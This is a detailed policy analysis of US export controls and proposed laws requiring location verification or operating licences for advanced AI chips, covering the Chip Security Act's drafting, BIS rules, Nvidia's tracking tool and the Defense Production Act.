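Thermal cameras form images from heat, which helps drivers see pedestrians at night and helps soldiers see targets. The control list puts many of them under entry 6A003, but a camera that takes no more than nine images a second can fall into a less restricted category, because it is of little use for tracking a moving target. The current regulation still requires a licence for these slower cameras if the exporter knows that one is going to a military user outside a group of mostly allied countries. When BIS revised the camera rules in May 2009, it also introduced a licence requirement for software that raises the frame rate of certain cameras (BIS 2009). Otherwise a buyer could have imported a slow camera and sped it up with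 a download. Software could also remove a location check from a chip's firmware, so BIS would probably need a similar control on that software.

The camera entry also contains a more demanding exemption from the stricter controls, for cameras in civilian passenger vehicles. To qualify, a camera must serve only to help the driver, and it must work only in the vehicle it was intended for or in an authorised maintenance facility. It must also contain an active mechanism that stops it from working when someone removes it from the vehicle. This is the closest any export rule comes to describing an AI chip that shuts down outside its permitted country. A carmaker may still use a camera without the mechanism if it is prepared to apply for the licences.

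Satellite-navigation receivers are a looser precedent. A receiver that keeps working at great height and speed can guide a missile. For years the US munitions list covered receivers designed to give a position above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more, and today's Commerce list covers airborne receivers that work above 600 metres a second. Neither rule required a cut-off, but makers wrote one into their firmware to avoid the controls. Some made it stricter than they needed to stay off the munitions list. Their receivers stop when they pass either limit, although the old rule applied only to receivers that worked beyond both. As a result, people who fly weather balloons have lost their position at 60,000 feet, even though the balloons move only as fast as the wind. A maker has little reason to design close to a legal limit when a mistake could make its product a munition, so harmless customers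 can end up with restrictions that no regulator wanted.

American law lets makers of machine tools decide whether to install a lock that disables a machine when it is moved. A precise five-axis machine can cut parts for missiles or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. DMG Mori, a large German-Japanese builder, warns buyers that its machines may disable themselves if someone moves them, and that it may refuse to restart a machine if doing so would break export rules. The American control list classifies machine tools mainly by precision and number of axes, and having a lock does not loosen the controls on a machine. The company has another reason to install one, because Japan also licenses exports of these machines and the company has to account for where they go.

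Only the vehicle-camera lock appears in the text of an American export rule, and even that is only a condition for easier export. The machine-tool lock most resembles what the Chip Security Act's supporters want from location verification, and it suggests that a maker may accept such a feature when it sells expensive equipment to a limited number of known customers. Nvidia sells in much the same way, although its customers resell and rent out what they buy far more often.

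### The diffusion rule and location checks

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, was the first major American rule to bring location verification into AI chip exports. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with a broad exception for companies from 18 allied countries. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cited ECRA as the authority for the whole rule.

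A company from outside the allied group could apply to become a "national validated end user", which would let it build large data centres in a particular country without a separate licence for each shipment. Its allowance in each country started at the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. In return, the applicant had to outline for BIS its ability to verify that its chips had not left the country, for example "from the ping times to nearby secure servers".

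This requirement was weak because it applied to the company running the data centre, not Nvidia, and the timing method was only an example. An applicant might have met it with guards and a good inventory. The rule's other security terms were firmer. Approved data centres had to install software and hardware to detect and defeat tampering, and twice a year they had to give the government a full count of their chips at each site. The rule might still have influenced Nvidia indirectly, since no chipmaker would want its customers to be denied 320,000 chips for lack of a firmware feature.

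BIS never had to judge an applicant's answer against a working system. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported. The formal repeal, which came only in November 2026, abolished the special authorisation for data centres and the location provision with it.

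### H200 sales to China

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case, after more than three years of presuming it would refuse them. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet.

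The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from chips meant for them. Its shipments of the chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any intended remote users in countries of concern. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before each shipment.

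None of these conditions requires a safety component. The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, not whether they can be located or disabled. But BIS could use the same testing procedure to enforce a hardware requirement, since the laboratory could also confirm that a security feature was present and working.

Another condition would make it harder to add a new component. The model must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a chip designed only for export does not qualify. Read literally, the condition would exclude a new version of the H200 with extra locks for the Chinese market, though perhaps not a firmware update to the existing version.

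The government sought money from these sales. President Trump had said he would allow H200 exports in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, and the day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25 per cent tariff on chips in the same performance range. Checks on how the chips are used depend heavily on what the Chinese buyer says about its own customers. A signed usage report from the chip would be better evidence, but Chinese buyers are the most likely to object to it.

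### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its next major rule, which targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to any data centre abroad that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA equates this to the maximum power of about 750 H100s. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites.

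According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not tell it enough about how it checks its customers. An operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs BIS's authorisation, even if its chips arrived years earlier. Operators that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence.

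WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether ECRA allows all of this. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access but that Congress has not passed. BIS answers that switching a chip to a forbidden use counts as a transfer inside the country, and it has long regulated transfers. This stretches the word "transfer" considerably, since the chip does not move. A condition that an exporter accepts before shipping is legally safer, because BIS can attach it to a physical export that the law plainly covers.

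The rule doesn't mention safety components, but it makes two kinds more useful. An exporter that must know who uses its chips could use reports from the hardware as well as the customer's paperwork. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence came eleven days after the rule took effect, though that tool would not reveal a tenant's parent company.

Location verification could also become a term of individual licences. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. BIS will judge each application on its merits, so it could approve a shipment to Malaysia on condition that the chips answer a timed ping every week, without first writing another rule. The main gap is that licence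 conditions would not cover customers in the five countries with a US headquarters or parent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that these customers need no licence, provided the supplier reports the sales every month.

### Easier exports for more secure chips

BIS could also reward security features through a general rule. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, drafted such a rule in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. It would tighten export limits on ordinary chips and loosen them for chips with approved security features.

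An exception in the diffusion rule let a company in most countries import up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. It set no total limit for each country, so a smuggler could use shell companies to get more than one allowance. Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 chips in countries that BIS trusted less, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Thailand. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the limit of 1,700.

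To get the certificate, a maker would have to show that its chip had at least one of two features. The first, available from 60 days after the rule's publication, would let BIS and the exporter regularly confirm that the chip had not moved to a forbidden country. The second, available from ten months after publication, would sharply reduce the chip's usefulness for forbidden purposes, for example by slowing its connections or withdrawing an operating licence. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and removing it from a thousand chips should cost far more than removing it from one. The maker would have to prove that the feature worked. BIS would certify each model once and could withdraw the certificate if someone broke the feature.

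The lower cap would only partly deter smuggling. A smuggler who wanted 50,000 chips needed about 30 shell companies under the old limit and would need 250 under the new one. Even at $5,000 each, those companies would cost $1.25 million, or 0.1 per cent of the chips' value. The lower cap would help mainly by giving investigators more chances to discover a false customer. The certificate matters more, because it would give honest buyers a reason to prefer chips that can be checked.

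Burga considered requiring the features in every exported chip and thought this reasonable for location verification, but feared that a blanket requirement for less mature mechanisms would force companies to install things that did not yet work well. An optional certificate avoids this. If no maker applies, the only result is that fewer chips are exported without a licence. If a certified feature proves easy to defeat, the country is no worse off than under the old limit of 1,700. Burga would not extend this arrangement to China or Russia, whose governments could afford to break the protection.

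The timetable looks optimistic. A maker could supply timed location checks within 60 days, but the draft also calls for tamper resistance, and nobody can redesign a chip's packaging in two months. BIS would have to accept the way current chips protect their keys. The ten months allowed for throttling is also well short of CNAS's estimate for hardened components, so the first certified versions would probably rely on firmware.

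Burga cites a 2016 change to the same regulations as evidence that such a bargain can work. Companies may now send sensitive technical data abroad without treating it as an export if they encrypt it to a set standard. In the 1990s, by contrast, export rules held back strong encryption. All the large American cloud companies offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise it. The precedent is encouraging, but it makes the proposal look somewhat more promising than it is, because customers wanted encrypted storage anyway and hardly anyone buys a GPU for a feature that lets a government locate it.

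A harder problem is that a chipmaker may not trust the reward to last. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, even though Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the rules. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Burga based the proposal on an import exception that was formally in force for 22 months before BIS deleted it, and a hardened chip could take longer than that to develop. A firmware location check is cheap enough that Nvidia could build one and accept the risk, but a company asked to spend several years developing a new chip would want a promise that the next administration could not easily withdraw. Congress could provide that by writing the reward into law.

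The basic idea still works without the exception. Four of the countries that Burga singled out, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, are among the five that now need licences under the November rule. BIS could exempt certified chips from that requirement, or promise to decide applications for them within a fixed number of days, and chipmakers would have much the same incentive.

### Domestic sales and rival suppliers

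A company that buys chips in California and runs them in Texas exports nothing and needs no licence, so BIS cannot set conditions. Export control therefore does very little to address the risk that a domestic AI developer will train a dangerous model. American buyers might still get the component, because designing separate silicon for each market is expensive. Nvidia, for example, made the A800 from the same silicon as the A100. A maker could easily put a security feature in every chip and turn it on only for export. Chips in American data centres would then contain the inactive feature, although no law required it there.

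BIS also has less influence when foreign buyers can shop elsewhere, which has gradually weakened its controls on thermal cameras. In 2009 BIS removed one licence requirement for certain cameras going to 36 destinations and asked exporters for reports twice a year instead. BIS's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) loosened the rules for allied countries again. The agency wanted American companies to compete on "a level playing field with foreign competitors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports* (2024). The same rule newly controlled certain very fast cameras, but in a category for temporary controls that BIS hopes other countries will adopt. If those countries do not, buyers can get similar cameras from them.

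For controls on emerging technologies, ECRA requires the government to consider whether the technology is available from foreign sources, whether a control would be effective, and how it would affect American research. SIA (2019), the chip industry's trade association, pointed this out in comments to BIS. A chipmaker resisting a location requirement would use the same arguments. These arguments are currently weaker for AI chips than for cameras, because there are few good substitutes for Nvidia's products and the foreign direct product rule covers most of the ones that exist.

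BIS has also tried to discourage buyers from choosing alternatives to American chips. In May 2025 it warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" American export rules. A Malaysian cloud company that needs American chips, software and customers has to take that warning seriously, but a data centre in China serving Chinese customers can largely ignore it. If the Chinese government objects to the components Washington requires in Nvidia's chips, it can tell the data centre's operator to buy from Huawei.

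## The Chip Security Act

BIS can already make location checks a condition of its export licences, but no law requires it to, and a later administration could drop the condition. The Chip Security Act would remove that choice by ordering the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The term covers any method of verifying that an exported chip has not gone somewhere forbidden, from a feature of the chip to a visit by an inspector. As of 5 December 2026 the act was not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but they had not released the final text and neither house had voted on the bill.

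### Nineteen months in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the bill on 8 May 2025. Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the House version.

The House drafters soon began to soften the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft of 15 July, doubled the time allowed, accepted inspections as an alternative to technology and added the bill's first language about kill switches. Six days later, trade associations for chipmakers and other technology companies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, urging it to consider other approaches before voting.

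In August, Huizenga prepared a version for that year's defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) was still a discussion draft and contained a drafter's bracketed question about which record exporters would have to keep. It did not become law. Nvidia was then a powerful opponent of such measures. According to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a related chip export bill removed from the same defence package.

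The committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The industry feedback shows in the drafts, since nearly every change after May 2025 made the bill less burdensome for chipmakers.

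Huizenga offered a much longer version in June 2026 as an amendment to the next defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out deadlines, exceptions and penalties in detail. It is a good guide to what the sponsors wanted by that summer, but it is only a proposed amendment, and the final defence bill may differ.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Senate's version carried the chip measures into the final negotiations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that it contained the Chip Security Act and two companions: the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the Match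 Act, which would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. However, Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, described the export ban as still a proposed amendment on 23 November and found nothing comparable in the bill the House had passed.

Democrats won control of the next Congress that month, which helped the sponsors. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill.

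On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed, shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified. The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the three bills had changed little. This was important because administrations usually lobby for last-minute changes while the two houses reconcile their versions. In November the Trump administration had given lawmakers comments on the bills without endorsing them.

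The act still needed a published text, a vote in each house and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law. The open disputes were about other matters. Twelve senators, including Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills, wanted the leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel (Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).

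### How the text changed

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | House drafts, July and August 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 |
| What the exporter must be able to verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | That the chip has not gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
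| Accepted methods | Any that verifies location | Timed pings, inspections, company certifications, others that Commerce approves | The same, with more companies allowed to certify |
| Products | AI chips and computers on the control list | The same, if marketed for AI data centres | The same, if designed or marketed for data centres; no central processors or network switches |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | At Commerce's discretion |
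| Later, stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Yes, on stricter conditions, with 30 days' notice |
| Penalties | None stated | None stated | Those of ECRA |

Huizenga's amendment narrows what an exporter must verify. Under Cotton's bill, an exporter had to tell BIS if it had credible information that a chip was anywhere other than the place named in its licence. The amendment covers only destinations of concern, meaning countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and any others that Commerce adds. If a chip licensed for Malaysia turned up in Thailand, the mechanism would not have to detect it. This makes the rule weaker but better suited to timed pings, which are too imprecise to tell some neighbouring countries apart.

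The list of accepted methods matters most to chipmakers. Huizenga's amendment names three: regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site, regular statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed pings from a trusted server. The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", though they come from a person rather than a chip. Commerce can approve other methods that give "significant confidence".

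An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore comply by periodically declaring that it still had all its chips. It would first have to certify, in a way that Commerce could verify, that it kept continuous control of the chips and handled their operation, repair and disposal. A foreign company could make the same declaration if Commerce judged it reliable. Read literally, the Act requires only the American company to certify its control, which is probably a drafting mistake.

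The act could therefore take full effect without any chip gaining a new component. The June text requires less than Warren's stated aim, which is for any chip leaving the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Commerce would decide which method is good enough, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might require pings from a new cloud firm in Malaysia but accept a statement from Microsoft in Ireland.

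This flexibility is sensible up to a point. Inspections are a serious alternative, as CSET's comparison showed. A statement is weaker evidence because it depends on the honesty and record-keeping of the company that makes it. A large American cloud company has a lot to lose by lying about its chips, but that is a much less convincing reason to trust a foreign firm that Commerce has merely judged reliable.

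### Deadlines and coverage

If the president signed Huizenga's text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by 29 July 2027, propose rules by 27 September, and issue a final rule by the end of the year. That would leave about three months for public comment and revisions, which is tight for a requirement covering several industries and dozens of countries.

Commerce would have to require chip security mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in its own report, so a reluctant department could limit what it had to require by recommending little more than inspections. The mechanisms would also have to use techniques that were feasible on the day the act became law. That would allow timed pings but exclude tamper-resistant hardware that nobody has yet built.

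The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, sent from one foreign country to another, or transferred to a new user or use within a foreign country. A chip already installed abroad would be unaffected until one of those things happened. The act would not directly affect chips already smuggled into China, although it might make new ones harder to obtain.

The June amendment covers the two main control-list entries for AI chips and computers, 3A090 and 4A090. It also covers 5A002.z, which is for encryption products that meet the AI-chip thresholds, as well as related entries and similar items. It excludes products that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is powerful enough to need a licence for export to China, but it would not need a chip security mechanism. Smugglers could turn to such cards, though the cards are much less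 convenient than data-centre chips for building a large cluster.

The mechanism requirements would not apply to a company that only manufactures chips to someone else's design, so they would cover Nvidia but not TSMC. However, Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and could demand information for it from anyone, including TSMC, involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing chips bound for export. Cotton's bill let Commerce ask only companies that held an export licence or other authorisation. The wider power would let Commerce build something close to the central registry that IAPS recommended.

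### Reports, stronger mechanisms and penalties

Cotton's bill required exporters to tell BIS promptly when they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require reports. If it does, a company would instead report when its mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern.

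The new trigger could be the more useful of the two. If 2,000 chips in Malaysia stopped answering pings, the exporter could argue under Cotton's wording that silence was not credible information about where they were. Under Huizenga's wording, the silence itself would be the reason to report. It would be a pity if Commerce chose not to use this power, because checks give investigators very little if nobody has to report the results.

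Revisions to the bill cut more from the later round of stronger mechanisms. Cotton wanted Commerce to study, within a year, how to check what chips were being used for and how to change the way smuggled chips worked. Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanism it found appropriate. The July 2025 draft deleted both topics. The June 2026 version moves the first assessment to two years after enactment, followed by one a year for three years, and says Commerce "may" require what it finds. It also directs Commerce to develop incentives for chipmakers to adopt the stronger mechanisms, and to recommend looser export limits for chips that contain them, as Burga proposed.

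The assessments would still have to consider any method that Commerce thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and workload reports would fit that description. If the Act were enacted at the end of 2026, the first assessment would be due at the end of 2028, and a requirement based on it could follow by the end of 2030. CNAS estimates that the first hardened chips could appear at roughly that time if work began in January 2027. But chipmakers would have little reason to start work in 2027 on a component that Commerce might not require.

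A waiver first appeared in the July 2025 draft. Commerce could use it only after extending the foreign direct product rule to rival foreign chips and finding that this had not solved the problem. Under the June text, Commerce would have to show that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips not subject to the requirement. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand. These conditions are demanding, but they would be easier to meet if Huawei exported enough good chips without tracking.

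The June amendment also fills a large gap by treating violations of the Act as violations of ECRA, with the same penalties. It carries over ECRA's confidentiality rules and ECRA's exemption from most of the procedures for challenging a federal rule in court. Companies would have a right to comment on the proposed rules but little chance of getting a judge to overturn them.

### Does the act forbid kill switches?

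Some supporters of the act have said that it forbids a kill switch. The June amendment addresses the subject in a list of rules of construction, which tell officials and judges how to read a statute. Under these rules, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism stops a chip from working outside a set area.

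The word "direct" is important because not directing the secretary of commerce to require kill switches is different from prohibiting the secretary from requiring them. The June amendment contains no such prohibition.

Commerce might still require an operating licence for exported chips in two ways. The first is through its power to demand stronger mechanisms after 2028. The assessments would cover methods of preventing unauthorised use, including an operating licence, and Commerce would be requiring it by choice rather than at Congress's direction. Chipmakers would reply that Congress named kill switches deliberately and cannot have meant to allow them under a vaguer clause. That argument is strong and a court might well accept it, but the limits on judicial review could make it hard to bring the question to court.

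The second way is the ordinary licensing power that BIS already has. Another rule of construction is evidently meant to preserve the secretary's "other enforcement authority" under ECRA and other laws. A chipmaker would gain little by arguing that "enforcement" means investigations and penalties, not licensing, because nothing else in the amendment takes the licensing power away. BIS could still approve a shipment on condition that the chips stop working when a licence lapses.

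So the supporters' claim is too strong. The act would not require a kill switch, and its wording would give Nvidia a good political argument against one, but the act would leave Commerce's existing powers unchanged.

The amendment treats hardware in the same way. It does not direct Commerce to mandate location verification that "requires physical changes to hardware", whereas the 2025 drafts referred to a "hardware-based" mechanism. The earlier wording might have cast doubt on the timed ping itself, which relies on a key stored in the silicon. The new wording clearly allows the use of features that chips already have. Similarly, the 2025 drafts disclaimed any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the later text says "meaningfully undermine". Almost any new firmware creates some small risk, so an opponent could have used the earlier phrase against every mechanism on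 the list.

The last rule of construction excludes chips inside the United States. The word "direct" makes no practical difference here, because the main requirement covers only chips going to, or moving within, a foreign country. The act would give Commerce no new power over chips that stay in the United States.

### Objections and replies

In July 2025, the trade associations mainly complained that nobody had tested location verification on a global scale or against people trying to defeat it. They said that controlled demonstrations did not reflect the difficulty of tracking tens of millions of chips and servers, and that many data centres keep their machines off the internet, so a ping cannot reach them. They wanted Congress to pay for more enforcement officers first, and the government's standards institute to study the technology before any law required it.

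Huizenga's amendment addresses some of this. It calls for a study before the rules, and inspectors could check the data centres that are offline. The standards institute is part of the Commerce Department, so Commerce could assign it the study.

Nvidia's own tool now covers about 100,000 GPUs, but these are only about 1 per cent or less of the total the associations had in mind, and they belong mostly to customers who chose to install it. This shows that the software runs on many machines but leaves open whether it can withstand a smuggler. The associations were right about that gap in the evidence, but it is a better reason to test the checks against mock smugglers during the first year than to wait, because the present system relies mainly on paperwork that smugglers already know how to forge.

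Nvidia has argued most forcefully that such features would create new vulnerabilities. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The argument is sound for a remote off switch, which any hostile government would want to take over. It is much weaker for a timed ping, which shows the server's operator roughly where the chip is but gives no control over it. The software in Nvidia's own tool only reads data from the machine, and its code is public, so customers can check what it does (TecnoAndroid).

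Another, less discussed security risk is that a government record of the location and user of every advanced chip abroad would be very useful to spies and thieves. The June amendment would have Commerce ask the public how companies should share this information securely, but it sets no standard for protecting the record once the government has it.

The associations also warned that the requirement would damage foreign trust in American technology. Cotton's bill had already stated the opposing case in its opening section, which says that better security would let the United States sell more chips to more countries with less delay. But foreign customers would have to accept the requirement with no guarantee of easier access to chips, since Commerce would only have to make recommendations about loosening the controls. The June text also requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in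 countries whose privacy or data laws restrict what a company can send abroad. Such laws could be a problem for a data centre in Europe.

There is a little evidence about how customers would react. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He worried about new rules "vilifying an entire region", but said that if promising to install Nvidia's tracking tool would help his customers get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". His answer suggests that customers will put up with a location check if it gets them chips sooner. However, he is only one seller, and his customers have few good alternatives to Nvidia. Buyers with other options may be less willing.

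### Nvidia's change of position

Fleet Intelligence customers install a small program on their servers to send data about their GPUs to an Nvidia cloud service. They can use the service to see all their machines on one screen, watch for faults and check that the chips are genuine. Nvidia advertised its fleet-management software as "opt-in" in December 2025, and Fleet Intelligence became generally available, free of charge, in May 2026.

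On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, so that they could use the results in BIS audits. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia's board had set up a committee to oversee export controls earlier that month, and the company now created three senior compliance and security roles reporting to Huang (Morales, 2026, in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

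This did not quite reverse Nvidia's 2025 position, which was about kill switches. But it is hard to reconcile with the view of Nvidia's industry association that tracking might be infeasible, because Nvidia evidently had the technology well before it required anyone to use it.

BIS's November rule and the Megaspeed investigation would have given Nvidia reason to watch neoclouds more closely even if the Chip Security Act had failed. But Nvidia made its announcement just before Huang's testimony, which suggests that Congress strongly influenced it. In the announcement, Nvidia twice promised to work with "Congress and the Administration", and it endorsed legislation to give BIS's new rule a firmer legal basis.

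Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how the location check will work in an audit (TecnoAndroid). It also has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse (TechRadar). The tool runs on the customer's own servers, so a smuggler could install it on some machines and ship the others to China. To detect this, someone would have to compare the tool's list of machines with Nvidia's sales records.

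The act would make this promise legally binding on Nvidia and extend it to AMD and other chip designers. It might not change Nvidia's practice much, because the company may already have built much of what it would need to comply. Foreign neoclouds could use Fleet Intelligence, American cloud companies could sign statements, and inspectors could visit the remaining customers.

### Foster's operating licences

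Foster wants a law that goes further than the Chip Security Act. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and to keep them from starting up unless they were properly licensed. The Act covers only tracking, so the bill he plans for 2027 would address the startup restriction.

This would bring back, in a stronger form, an idea the House drafters dropped in July 2025, when they removed the study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would also apply, since the issuer could turn a chip off by withholding its licence. The rule of construction in the Chip Security Act would not stop Foster, because it governs only how people read that act, and a later Congress can pass a different one.

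Requiring licences would be harder than requiring location checks, both politically and technically. Foster's party will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could veto the bill, and chipmakers that have come to accept location checks would probably fight a licence requirement. A firmware version could be ready fairly quickly but would be easier to defeat than a hardened one. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and chipmakers then started work on a hardened version, CNAS's estimates imply that the first chips would appear between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031.

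Foster would also have to decide which chips need a licence. If the requirement covered only exports, it would extend a system that BIS already runs, and Commerce might be able to introduce much of it without a new law. A requirement for every advanced processor would also cover chips in the American data centres where developers train most of the leading models. Neither ECRA nor the Chip Security Act reaches those data centres.

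## Production orders, supply-chain bans and government purchasing

To require a component in chips that stay in the United States, the president would have to use other laws. The most powerful is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute that lets the government direct private industry for the national defence. The DPA can give the government's orders for Nvidia's chips priority over other customers' orders, but it is doubtful whether it can change what Nvidia builds. Emergency and supply-chain laws are better suited to excluding foreign equipment than to requiring protective components. Government purchasing may achieve more, at least when the component is cheap.

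### Whether the Defense Production Act is in force

Congress has always given the DPA an expiry date and has renewed it more than 50 times. The latest renewals have been short. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed that October and November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the annual defence bill extended it to 30 September. A stopgap spending law moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), so the DPA was still in force on 5 December.

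Another extension of the DPA looked likely. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for a further stopgap to 31 March 2027. But the stopgap would mainly cover spending, so extending the DPA would require a separate clause, as it did in September.

A short lapse would do little harm to ordinary defence work. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies could not issue new priority orders, but existing ones would continue. A lapse would be a bigger problem for a hardened component, which would take a chipmaker years to design.

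### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the DPA contains a power to set priorities and a power to allocate. Under the priorities power, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, counted more than 300,000 uses of this power a year by the Pentagon alone. Suppose Nvidia has promised 50,000 chips to Microsoft when the Pentagon places a priority order for 5,000. Nvidia must fill the Pentagon's order before Microsoft's, but the chips themselves stay the same. Even if the Pentagon could specify a new component, its order would cover only the 5,000 chips it was buying.

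The allocation power could apply to private sales. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the national defence requires. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal think tank LawAI, suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing requirements written by BIS. One requirement might be that a data centre's chips respond to location checks. LawAI thinks this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and is unlikely to happen. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

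The DPA also limits when the president can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, which would be easy enough to argue for AI chips. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. This is much harder to argue, because the reason for requiring a safety component is not a shortage of chips for defence. Even if the Pentagon had all the chips it needed, the government would still object to other chips that lacked the component.

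Congress may narrow Title I further. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the DPA until 2031 but allow the president to use the priorities power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. An amendment to the defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. CNAS thought chip firms would need at least 18 months to develop hardened components, so even with the extension, the power might run out just as the first ones appeared.

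### Whether an order can dictate a design

In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing how far Title I goes. Its contract to use Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to invoke the DPA if Anthropic refused.

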